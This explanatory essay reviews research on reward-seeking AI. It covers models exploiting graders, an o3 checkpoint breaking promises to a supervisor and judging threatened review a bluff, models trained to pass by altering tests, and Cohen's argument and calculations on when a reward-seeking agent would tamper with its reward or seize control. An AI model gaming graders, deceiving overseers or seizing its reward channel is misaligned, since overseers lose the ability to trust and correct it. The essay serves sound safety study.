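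Anthropic has found similar reasoning in its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a tendency to reason about how outputs will be graded, with only modest effects on behaviour, and calls it a trend worth watching. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in ordinary use. The model did not always put this awareness into words. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of cheating was high. In 6%, the model was actively exploiting the grader.

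Turner points out that a model could produce a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" for several reasons. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating what it has read about how AI systems think. It may want reward as a means to something else, or value it for its own sake. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) addresses part of this problem by scoring separately whether a model's reasoning mentions a grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, and expresses suspicion of a test.

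Researchers can test such thoughts, like internal plans, by altering them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model was therefore using the representation to earn reward, but it could do that whether it valued reward or only wanted to do well.

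### A choice between an instruction and a reward

*A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning about Reward* describes a test close to the one with the two switches. The user asks for an even number, and a hint in the prompt suggests that an odd number will earn the reward. The task takes no skill, so if the model gives an odd number, the reason is not that the instruction was too hard.

The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model, however the researchers phrased the instructions. It still did so when they wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint even when warned that the developers did not want this, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of those cases, it decided the threat of review was a bluff.

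This is good evidence that the late model's choices did not simply follow the user's instruction, but it is less clear that they followed reward. The model considered many theories about what the puzzle was for, and could have taken a conspicuous hint as part of the puzzle. The behaviour persisted when the researchers renamed the reward field to check whether one particular label was responsible. In the comments below the post, one of the researchers rejected the description of the model as "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

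Højmark and colleagues had less success with tests in which the prompt states what the grader rewards. Early and late versions of o3 both tended to do what the grader rewards, but this tendency did not consistently rise in the tests from the early version to the late one. Across five further tests of reward-seeking, each version scored higher on two, and they tied on one. Adding a single line could reverse the result for GPT-5.5.

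### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test, so that the prompt contained no obvious conflict. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another, while the other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe what people and graders prefer, but never how AI models behave, so the model has no example to copy.

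The researchers chose styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Let R be the share of programs that use double quotes. The measure of reward-seeking is

R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

A model that always follows the grader scores 1 − 0 = 1, and one that always follows users scores 0 − 1 = −1. A model with a fixed habit of using double quotes scores 1 − 1 = 0. (For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log odds, so that changes near 0% or 100% would still register.)

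Reversing the preferences rules out habit. The test also makes users' preferences conflict with the grader's, because a model that learned only that the grader liked double quotes might infer that users liked them too and switch to help users. The researchers saw this kind of inference in their early experiments.

To validate the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the intended target for the grader and leadership versions. It also did so for the user version on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks that version leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, which may explain this. A change in the measure during training is therefore more informative than its value at any one time.

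The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the same o3 training run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of three alternatives (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) grew between the first checkpoint and the last. Its preferences among those three alternatives changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

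Quotation marks are trivial, so the researchers ran a second experiment about honesty. To get the access it needed for a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

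| What the grader rewards | What leadership wants | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | Finishing the task | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs in how often the model broke its promise grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The belief in the first row changed the late checkpoint's behaviour little, since that checkpoint already broke its promise about as often before reading any documents. The second row is more informative because the model became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A test about falsifying logs gave a similar result.

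The method also detected the effect of training a model to cheat. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. On short tasks, the trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned. A narrow habit of altering tests would not explain why the models also changed their programming style to suit the grader.

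These experiments are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend on what it thinks will earn reward, but they differ from the ideal test in several ways. The late checkpoint's reasoning sometimes mentioned the grader's preference, but almost never the opponent's. In some cases the model may not have recalled that leadership wanted something else, so it never had to choose between the two preferences. In at least one case, though, it recalled both and still broke its promise.

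The rise also comes from a single training run, and the researchers mostly used short, simple programming tasks. They did not compare training with short and long horizons, or on narrow and varied sets of tasks, so the results cannot show whether horizon length or task variety caused the rise.

The conflicting results from prompt-based tests are a further reason for caution. Højmark and colleagues attribute them to models' growing tendency to reason about the test, and note that the late checkpoint had also become worse at following instructions in general. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers distrusted the prompt-based results partly because they had expected reward-seeking to rise. It is therefore less impressive that their preferred method agreed with that expectation.

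### Habits, reward and passing the task

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's beliefs about a grader guide its behaviour. The grader can be a monitor or an evaluator outside training. Like *Physics of RL*, they do not distinguish between seeking reward as an end and seeking it as a means. A model could meet this definition in programming tests and still behave differently elsewhere.

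The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". One example of a reflex is Claude Opus's habit of making its work sound more successful than it was. The model readily accepts that a particular user dislikes this, but keeps doing it. A model trying to please the user, or even a careless judge standing in for the user, should stop once it knows the habit is unwelcome. Nostalgebraist thinks many familiar faults of AI models are leftover habits of this kind.

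A researcher who had worked on the metagaming study objected that evidence from several models contradicts this view. nostalgebraist agreed that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but maintained that their behaviour depends on the context. Another commenter doubted that the distinction between reflexes and the pursuit of reward would last, because more varied training would probably make the reflexes more sophisticated and more responsive to the situation. If so, reward-seeking could develop gradually out of habits, and a model tested on one kind of task could be at any stage of that development.

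Even flexible behaviour could be explained by more than one aim. When METR and Redwood Research examined a security incident involving OpenAI's agents, the agents' most common stated reason for joining in was to learn how their task was scored so that they could trick the scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A reward-seeker would want to know this, but so would an agent with a strong drive to pass its task, because the scorer determines what counts as a pass.

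The promise experiment distinguishes some of these aims. An agent that only wanted to finish the programming would have broken its promise whatever the grader rewarded, but the late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is evidence against a simple drive to finish the work, but not against a drive to pass, if passing means satisfying the grader. To distinguish that drive from reward-seeking, researchers would have to convince an agent that passing would earn it no reward, or that it could get reward without passing, and then see whether it chose passing or reward.

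## Whether practical training approaches AIXI

In July 2026, AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation, announced that it would study advanced AI through the theory of AIXI. Its founders expect agents trained by continual reinforcement learning over long horizons to approach "some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. In continual reinforcement learning, the environment keeps changing and the agent never stops learning, whereas the weights of the language models discussed so far stay fixed after training.

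The founders add that the claim needs more rigour, and they are unsure how closely agents will converge or by what path. They do not know how best to model an agent that reasons about itself as it improves, or how a network's size and limited computing power affect its preference for simple explanations. They also ask whether a better ideal predictor than AIXI's might exist. One founder, Cole Wyeth, provisionally takes a "modest stance" that does not depend on convergence. On this view, AIXI is worth studying because it is the simplest model that contains the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

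The claim is about successive, increasingly powerful systems, but most of the relevant theorems describe a single agent that has unlimited computing power from the start and behaves more like AIXI as it gains experience.

### Replacing AIXI's search with learning

Before each action, AIXI compares everything it could do in every world it considers possible. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, described an agent called Self-AIXI that replaces most of this search with learning. Like AIXI, it assigns probabilities to environments. It also assigns probabilities to policies, according to how well each one fits its own past actions, and uses them to predict what it will do next. It values action a after history h at

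Q(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h) Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Q_ν^π(h, a).

Here w(ν | h) is the probability of environment ν, and ω(π | h) is the probability that the agent behaves like policy π. Q_ν^π(h, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following π in ν. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. AIXI's formula maximises over actions at every future step, while Self-AIXI's maximises only over the present action.

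This can still produce good long-term behaviour, because the agent learns from its own improvements. Suppose the soup robot expects to wander whatever it does now. When it is holding a bowl of soup, it can tell that putting the bowl on the table is better than wandering, so it does that. It then expects to do the same next time, which makes cooking the soup more valuable and, later, opening the cabinet too.

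Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero as the agent gains experience. The proof assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers, and that the agent's own policy is among those it uses to predict itself. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its shortfall from optimal play is not much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes.

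This last assumption excludes an agent in the two-state world that expects to move at random after it visits B. Such an agent stays in A and never learns that it could do better, which is the same trap that can stall meta-RL. Each of its choices is the best one given how it expects to behave later, but AIXI with a long horizon would have gone to B at once.

Kim and Lee replace the assumption with a small, constant rate of random actions. (Yegon Kim is now a research fellow at AIXI Labs.) Their agent, AIQI, also does without a model of the environment. It keeps a mixture of hypotheses about how much return will follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. It can learn from an action only after receiving the rewards that count towards that action's return. If it counts ten rewards per action, then at step 100 the latest action it can learn from is the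 one it took at step 90.

For any tolerance ε, Kim and Lee show how to set up AIQI so that its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, eventually stays within ε of the best possible value in the true environment. It also comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value, which is AIXI's standard. An agent without a built-in world model can therefore, in principle, do about as well as AIXI. This matters for language models because developers mostly train them with model-free methods.

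However, "eventually" can be a very long time. With ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's settings have the agent predict returns over 917 steps and act at random at most once in 10,000 steps. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and, to get a reward, must take three particular actions in a row that it expects to be useless. Random exploration would produce that sequence about once in 8 trillion steps.

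AIQI also needs a "grain of truth", meaning that its hypotheses must include the true relation between its actions and their returns. That relation depends on how AIQI will behave later, which in turn depends on its hypotheses. The known solution to this circularity uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can also query the device.

A network trained by gradient descent meets none of these conditions exactly. A Bayesian mixture never discards a hypothesis that could still be true, so later evidence can always make it more probable again. But a network has a limited number of weights, and training on one task can overwrite what it learned from another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kim and Lee say that the theory of universal agents does not address these problems because it assumes a perfect Bayesian learner. Their theorem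 therefore does not show whether a real network could learn continually.

Catt and colleagues make a similar distinction in a table of methods, where they mark AIXI and Self-AIXI as Bayes-optimal but impractical, and the game-playing systems MuZero and DQN as practical but not Bayes-optimal. They also tested simplified versions of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five small environments. The simplified Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in two, which suggests that self-prediction is a workable substitute for search on small problems.

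Agents that approach AIXI's performance can still differ from it in how they learn from people's behaviour. If a record of someone's actions contains enough information for any agent to learn to act optimally, AIXI will learn to do so. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI may not, because it learns what each action was worth to the person who took it. If a cook always drops the pot, AIQI would learn from the cook's records that picking up pots is a mistake. Language models are first trained on a vast record of human behaviour, so this difference could matter in practice.

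### Learning to predict as AIXI does

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. If the shortest program that produces a stream of data is N bits long, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N errors before it predicts the rest perfectly.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train ordinary neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a very simple programming language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. Training on millions of these sequences is a form of meta-learning in which each program is a task. In theory, a network trained on enough of them would converge to Solomonoff induction as the limits on program length, running time and output length were relaxed.

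That conclusion assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that the training algorithm will find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. In their experiments, larger networks predicted better, and those trained on random programs did somewhat better than chance on other tasks, such as reversing strings. The largest transformers (the type of network behind most language models) almost exactly matched the optimal predictions on a simpler family of sequences, for which researchers can compute them. But they failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, whereas the ideal predictor would have kept improving with more data.

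The experiment is evidence that training can approximate part of AIXI's predictor. Because these networks never acted or received a reward, it does not test whether training produces AIXI's planning or its goal.

An approximate predictor can also be excellent on average and terrible in rare cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total training loss is η bits above the minimum. In an environment that made up a share w of the training distribution, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most about log₂(1/w). The approximate predictor's error can reach about

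log₂(1/w) + η/w.

If η is only 0.01, both terms are about 10, ignoring constant factors, for an environment with a share of 2^(−10). For a share of 2^(−30), the first term is 30 and the second is more than 10 million. However, the extra error averaged over the training distribution is at most 0.007, so it would barely affect ordinary test scores.

Li and Teng prove that such predictors exist, but do not show that training tends to produce them. The possibility is more worrying for an agent than for a passive predictor, because an agent's actions affect which situations it encounters. An agent that searches for the highest predicted return may choose actions that lead to unusual situations where its predictions are too optimistic. AIXI can be wrong too, but it would at least make the best use of the evidence under its prior.

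Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make the best current case that leading AI models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They cite a proof that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute, so the network is biased towards simple functions before training begins. They also point out that transformers come closer to general-purpose computers when they write out their reasoning, and that language models learn from examples in a prompt in a way that resembles Bayesian inference.

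However, Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this preference extends to all short programs, and how practical training methods affect it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a model can predict text well without weighting programs by their length, since it might only have learned statistical regularities. Testing a model on the digits of an obscure square root would help distinguish these possibilities. The digits look random, but a short program generates them, so Solomonoff induction would eventually predict them almost perfectly, while a predictor that relied on digit frequencies would do no better than chance.

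Ebtekar and colleagues also address the problem that "short" depends on the programming language. They propose measuring the length of programs that can access all the information a learner already has, such as the contents of the web. They prove that another predictor can then do much better only if its code contains extra information about the data. This makes the choice of language much less arbitrary for prediction. Leike and Hutter showed that agents have no comparable guarantee. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) treats AIXI as an idealisation of the simplicity bias in large networks, and notes that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. Two networks that prefer simple explanations could therefore explore very differently.

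### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can rewrite the player's mind. Under AIXI's assumptions, its policy likewise lies outside the world it acts on. By contrast, a real AI system runs on computers that can break down, and its developers can retrain it.

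AIXI cannot correct this assumption by learning. It considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. Self-AIXI models its own behaviour, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that it still doesn't treat itself as part of the environment.

The most obvious fix is to have the agent predict its actions and percepts together as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, this predictor can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. The failure occurs partly because some programs stop producing output, which makes the predictor's probabilities add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, but nobody knows whether this also works for environments that involve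 chance. It is also unknown whether the agent would ever choose the actions that cause the failure itself.

A more successful repair uses a reflective oracle to include the agent in its own hypotheses about the world. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, and a known procedure approximates such an agent by revising its answers indefinitely. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself. Real agents also have to decide how long to think. The Sokoban network gave up points to gain time for planning, whereas AIXI finishes its calculations before the world can change.

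An agent might avoid a reward button to protect what it now wants, as Turner and Byrnes suggested, or earn reward to keep its influence, like Mallen and Shlegeris's schemers. AIXI could not act for either reason, because it assumes that nothing can change its policy. A language model that understands its training could, so AIXI is a poor guide to whether it has these motives.

### Developers use reward as a signal

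A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement accepted that theorists can probably define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to think that popular training methods produce such a sequence. In the theory of AIXI, reward is the quantity to maximise. Developers use reward to tell a model what they want, and they would have no use for a model that maximised reward but ignored what they wanted.

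In a simple game that the agent is too weak to cheat, the reward number matches the message it is meant to convey. More capable agents can make the two differ. Michael Cohen and colleagues have argued that, under certain conditions, AIXI-like agents will interfere with their reward whatever reward scheme their designers choose. The commenter did not find this surprising, because the problem these agents solve never required reward to convey a message.

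According to the commenter, developers have settled on pretraining followed by episodic reinforcement learning because the training signal works fairly well in this setup. People can judge a short, finished piece of work more easily than an endless stream of behaviour, and pretraining may make it easier to predict what a model will learn from their judgement. The commenter therefore expects developers to be slow to abandon this approach, and to move to longer or continual training only if the signal still works there. The commenter suggested studying a different problem, the assistance game, in which an AI tries to help a person and must work out what that person wants.

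This is a strong objection to treating AIXI as the natural end point of training. A member of AIXI Labs said in reply to another comment that the lab would, if anything, argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

Work on AIXI does address the purpose of reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes reward as a way to express satisfaction with an agent, and says that designers must ensure that solving the task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. As long as that condition holds, an agent that only wants reward behaves as its developers hope. The reward signal then seems to be working, and developers can correct only the failures they notice. The condition may fail later, when the agent becomes able to fool its graders or tamper with the scoring.

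OpenAI's o3 gives some support to both sides. OpenAI trained it much as the commenter recommends, and its choices still came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. But OpenAI noticed some of its misbehaviour, and after safety training this had almost disappeared from the test about falsifying logs.

Developers may also have good reasons to adopt continual learning. An assistant that learns a company's software over several months would be more useful than one that starts afresh with each task. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that developers could overcome a shortage of training data by having models learn from their own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a growing body of work extending reinforcement learning to multi-step tasks and long-horizon planning.

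These trends do not necessarily lead to continual reinforcement learning. A task with 300 tool calls is long, but it ends, and the next one starts from a clean state. An assistant can also learn continually without reward, by keeping notes or training on new documents. To train it continually on reward, somebody would have to supply a trustworthy reward for months. Sales figures or the number of customer complaints closed would be easy to collect, but an agent could raise either without doing what its developers want. Developers would train on such measures only if they cared more about constant learning than about the quality of the reward, which is possible in a competitive market but has not been usual so far.

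### What AIXI can predict about trained systems

AIXI is most useful for conditional predictions. If an agent plans well over a long horizon, cares only about a reward signal, and believes it can safely raise that signal by interfering with it, AIXI's formula implies that the agent will interfere whenever this has the highest expected return. Whether training produces such an agent is a separate question.

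Researchers could also test part of the convergence claim using the theory's exact predictions about exploration, such as the threshold of 9 remaining steps in the two-state world. They could give successive generations of models many similar small worlds, state the odds, and vary the number of steps remaining. If the models are converging towards AIXI's way of choosing, later generations should switch from staying to exploring closer to the calculated threshold, without any training on such problems. Mikulik and colleagues made similar comparisons with small networks, but they had trained those networks on the same tasks.

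Success on such a test would not establish the model's goal, because a model whose only goal was to follow instructions would make the same choices when asked to maximise points. Researchers would also need tests in which the choices that maximise reward differ from those that achieve the intended result.

The phrase "some version of AIXI" makes the claim harder to test as a whole. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including one that never explores. Versions with different priors can therefore behave in opposite ways, so the claim is little help in predicting how a trained system will act unless it specifies which version the system approaches.

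## How episode length and reward-seeking change the risk

A reward-seeking agent might only cheat on its current task, or it might try to take permanent control of whatever supplies its reward, depending largely on how far ahead it looks. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in detail for the second outcome in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their argument rests on six assumptions, at least one of which can fail when the agent's horizon is short.

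### Two explanations of the same reward

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and an agent receives that number as its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses this example to argue that an agent can go wrong even without the usual problem of designers measuring the wrong thing.

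The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways: its reward is the number on the box (the "distal" hypothesis) or the number the camera sees (the "proximal" hypothesis). Both fit the agent's experience equally well as long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, but they lead to different plans. An agent that believes the distal hypothesis should improve the world, while one that believes the proximal hypothesis should make sure the camera always sees a 1.

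The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding up a card that reads 1 while the box reads 0.6. If it then receives a reward of 1, the distal hypothesis is false. The designers cannot arrange a test that refutes the proximal hypothesis, because everything they tell the agent about its goal must reach it through some physical channel. Cohen and colleagues conclude that when people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may decide that sending the reward satisfied them.

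An interviewer suggested showing the agent examples of tampering and marking them as invalid, perhaps by pressing a button. Cohen replied that a longer version of the proximal hypothesis would still fit the examples, with reward being what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Enough such corrections might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent dismisses it, and Cohen would like people to investigate this.

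### The six assumptions

The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its world, including where its reward comes from. Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts to find out what earns points.

Critics dispute this step most, because an agent might understand where reward comes from and still care about something else. Cohen answers that unless an agent is trying to get reward, it is unlikely to get far more than any person could. Part of the disagreement is about words. Some people would say that a chess program wants to win, whereas Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes only from winning. Both descriptions predict the same moves, but Cohen's raises the questions of what convinced the program and whether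 anything could change that belief.

The video-game example is limited, however, because the agent can see its score and has to learn from it during the game, whereas a language model often has to work without seeing any score.

The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, which includes gathering information when doing so is worthwhile. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce such agents but does not think this is inevitable, because a pessimistic agent that Cohen designed violates the assumption.

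The third is that the agent does not start with an overwhelming preference for the distal hypothesis. Whether this holds depends on the agent's task. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell. Under AIXI's weighting, a hypothesis that takes 30 more bits to describe starts with about a billionth of the weight, so the program would never test it. But an agent that does useful work in the real world may already need to model computers and cameras, in which case the proximal hypothesis adds little to what it has to represent.

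The fourth assumption is that testing the two hypotheses is cheap. As an invented example, suppose an agent earns 0.8 points per step by honest work and would earn 1 if it controlled what the camera saw. It gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1%, and the test costs 1 point. If taking control after a successful test were free and certain, the test would be worth about

0.01 × 0.2 × L − 1

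with L steps left. This is positive only if L is above 500. Over 100 steps the agent would lose 0.8 points on average by testing, while over 10,000 steps it would gain 19. Cohen accepts that this assumption can fail for an agent with a short horizon, because an experiment then uses up more of the time the agent cares about.

The fifth assumption is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably gain lasting control of its reward. If the agent just held up a card, people would notice and switch it off, so Cohen thinks it would need to take over the world and would then use every available resource to protect the camera, even from comets. An agent that cares only about expected reward has no reason to stop at a one in a million chance of losing its reward if more effort could reduce that to one in ten million.

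The interviewers found this step hard to accept and asked why an agent clever enough to deflect comets would not just edit its own code to give itself maximum reward. Cohen replied that editing the code would bring maximum reward only until somebody shut the agent down, so a far-sighted agent would also need control of its surroundings. An interviewer also pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it would be very hard.

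The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for control, if winning is possible. Cohen describes this as a contest over energy, which people need to grow food and the agent wants for its defences. Other AI systems might not help people win. If those systems also sought reward over the long term, the strongest agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

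Cohen says the argument moves our uncertainty about the future into the assumptions, which fairly describes its value. The argument does not show that anyone will build such an agent. We also learn little from it about weaker agents, because Cohen doubts that trying to seize the reward channel would be a good plan for an agent that could not keep control of it.

### Why the horizon changes what control is worth

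A simple calculation shows how much the risk depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose honest work earns the maximum reward until people stop the reward for good, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. Suppose also that the agent can try to take control immediately. If it succeeds, its reward is permanently safe, and if it fails, it gets nothing.

Over one week, honest work earns about 99.99% of the greatest possible reward, so the agent should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 99.99% sure of success. Over 100 years, honest work earns about 63% of the maximum, so any chance of success above about 63% would be enough. Over 1,000 years, the threshold falls to about 10%.

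The real difference is probably larger, because a takeover would need time to prepare. If the preparations took a month, an agent that cared only about this week's reward would gain nothing from them. A far-sighted agent could also wait years for its chances to improve before making an attempt.

### Where an episode ends

Developers cannot limit an agent's horizon just by declaring that an episode lasts a week. In a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is a natural unit the developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the span over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to the end of June, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because no update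 can depend on anything that happens after June.

An agent trained on short episodes can still learn to give up reward in one episode and increase it in the next. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, the agent should take the point, since giving earns it nothing that day. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, simple policy-gradient methods learned to take it. But Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, sometimes learned to give, even when the algorithm ignored all reward from later days.

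This can happen because an agent tends to repeat itself. Suppose it gives and takes equally often overall, but repeats the previous day's action 90% of the time. When it gives, it has received a gift from the day before 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9. When it takes, it has received a gift only 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2. A training method that compares these averages will favour giving, although a gift doesn't increase reward on the day it is given. The method therefore favours an agent that sacrifices reward in one episode for the sake of the next.

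Selecting among whole agents can have a similar effect. If developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour agents that gave up points in earlier games to prepare for the last one. Carlsmith recommends examining the details of the training process and running experiments, rather than relying on which unit of time developers call an episode.

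### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Even if episode length is measured correctly, it limits only what training directly rewards, and a model can still learn goals that extend past the episode. Suppose a model is rewarded for how many gold coins it has after ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible within ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals can earn full reward, so training might not correct the second.

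Carlsmith argues that a model which seeks reward over a month-long episode has a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward within the month. It therefore begins to resemble a schemer, which pursues reward only as a means to later aims. But month-long training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about later centuries, and it penalises the model for giving up reward within the month for the sake of something later.

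Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained over months would be more used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so it would already have many of the habits needed to pursue a long-term goal. Carlsmith also has an intuition, which he admits he can't clearly justify, that a model which cares about the next year is more likely to care about the indefinite future than one which cares about the next five minutes.

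In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argued against expecting a takeover based on the length of training tasks. Shah roughly guessed that developers would not run reinforcement learning over year-long tasks, but perhaps over "a week or a month at most". Wiblin, the interviewer, wrote more firmly in the episode summary that reinforcement learning was then running over a week at most.

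Shah infers that the model would by default cheat to get a high score by the end of the week, and that it would want to take over the world only if it had a goal with a much longer horizon. Shah accepts that deceptive habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, but does not think we should expect this.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers long-term ambitions from reward hacking alone, but it is weaker as a forecast because it depends on developers keeping episodes short and on models not learning goals that extend beyond an episode. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported in July that a model trained for long-running tasks was more persistent than earlier models and took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had missed. Persistence within a task is compatible with Shah's prediction, since a model can persistently pursue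 a goal that ends when the task does.

Developers have commercial reasons to want longer horizons. A company may want an AI system to maximise the company's profit over the next year, but Carlsmith points out that there isn't time to train the system on many year-long attempts. The company could instead reward the system each day for actions that look likely to raise profit in the long run. If this worked as intended, the system would pursue results much later than any that affected its training. It might also pursue the wrong results, because an evaluator predicting a plan's long-term effects cannot easily tell whether a plan that raises profit also does hidden damage.

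### A sealed room

Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including myopia (caring only about near-term reward), imitating people, avoiding risk and inferring what people want from their behaviour. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* presents a detailed myopic design. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward.

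BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. If the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends first, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, when the episode's rewards are already fixed. A plan to gain power outside would therefore not increase the reward it maximises.

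Since BoMAI plans explicitly for the current episode, it avoids the accidental incentives that Carlsmith describes. But it must still learn how the world works, and it could learn something like the proximal hypothesis. For instance, it might believe that its reward is whatever the computer's memory holds, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory. An agent with this belief would have a reason to influence the outside world even after its episode ended.

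The design discourages such beliefs by penalising memory. Each of BoMAI's possible world models is a program with limited memory for predicting what happens during an episode and unlimited memory for working out what happens between episodes. A model that needs ℓ cells of the limited memory receives a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, needing 20 more cells cuts a model's weight by a factor of about a million. A model that follows the effects of the agent's actions out into the world and back to its reward should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode.

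The safety theorem assumes that this is always so for sufficiently accurate models. Under that assumption, the probability that BoMAI will eventually use only harmless models, and do so forever, approaches 1 as β approaches 0. A public leaderboard of game-playing agents offers some loose support for the assumption, since successful agents used more memory in larger environments. The theorem does not guarantee good behaviour before BoMAI settles on harmless models, although the paper argues that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

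Like the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed, BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor. The mentor takes over for whole episodes, with probability

min(1, η × expected information gain),

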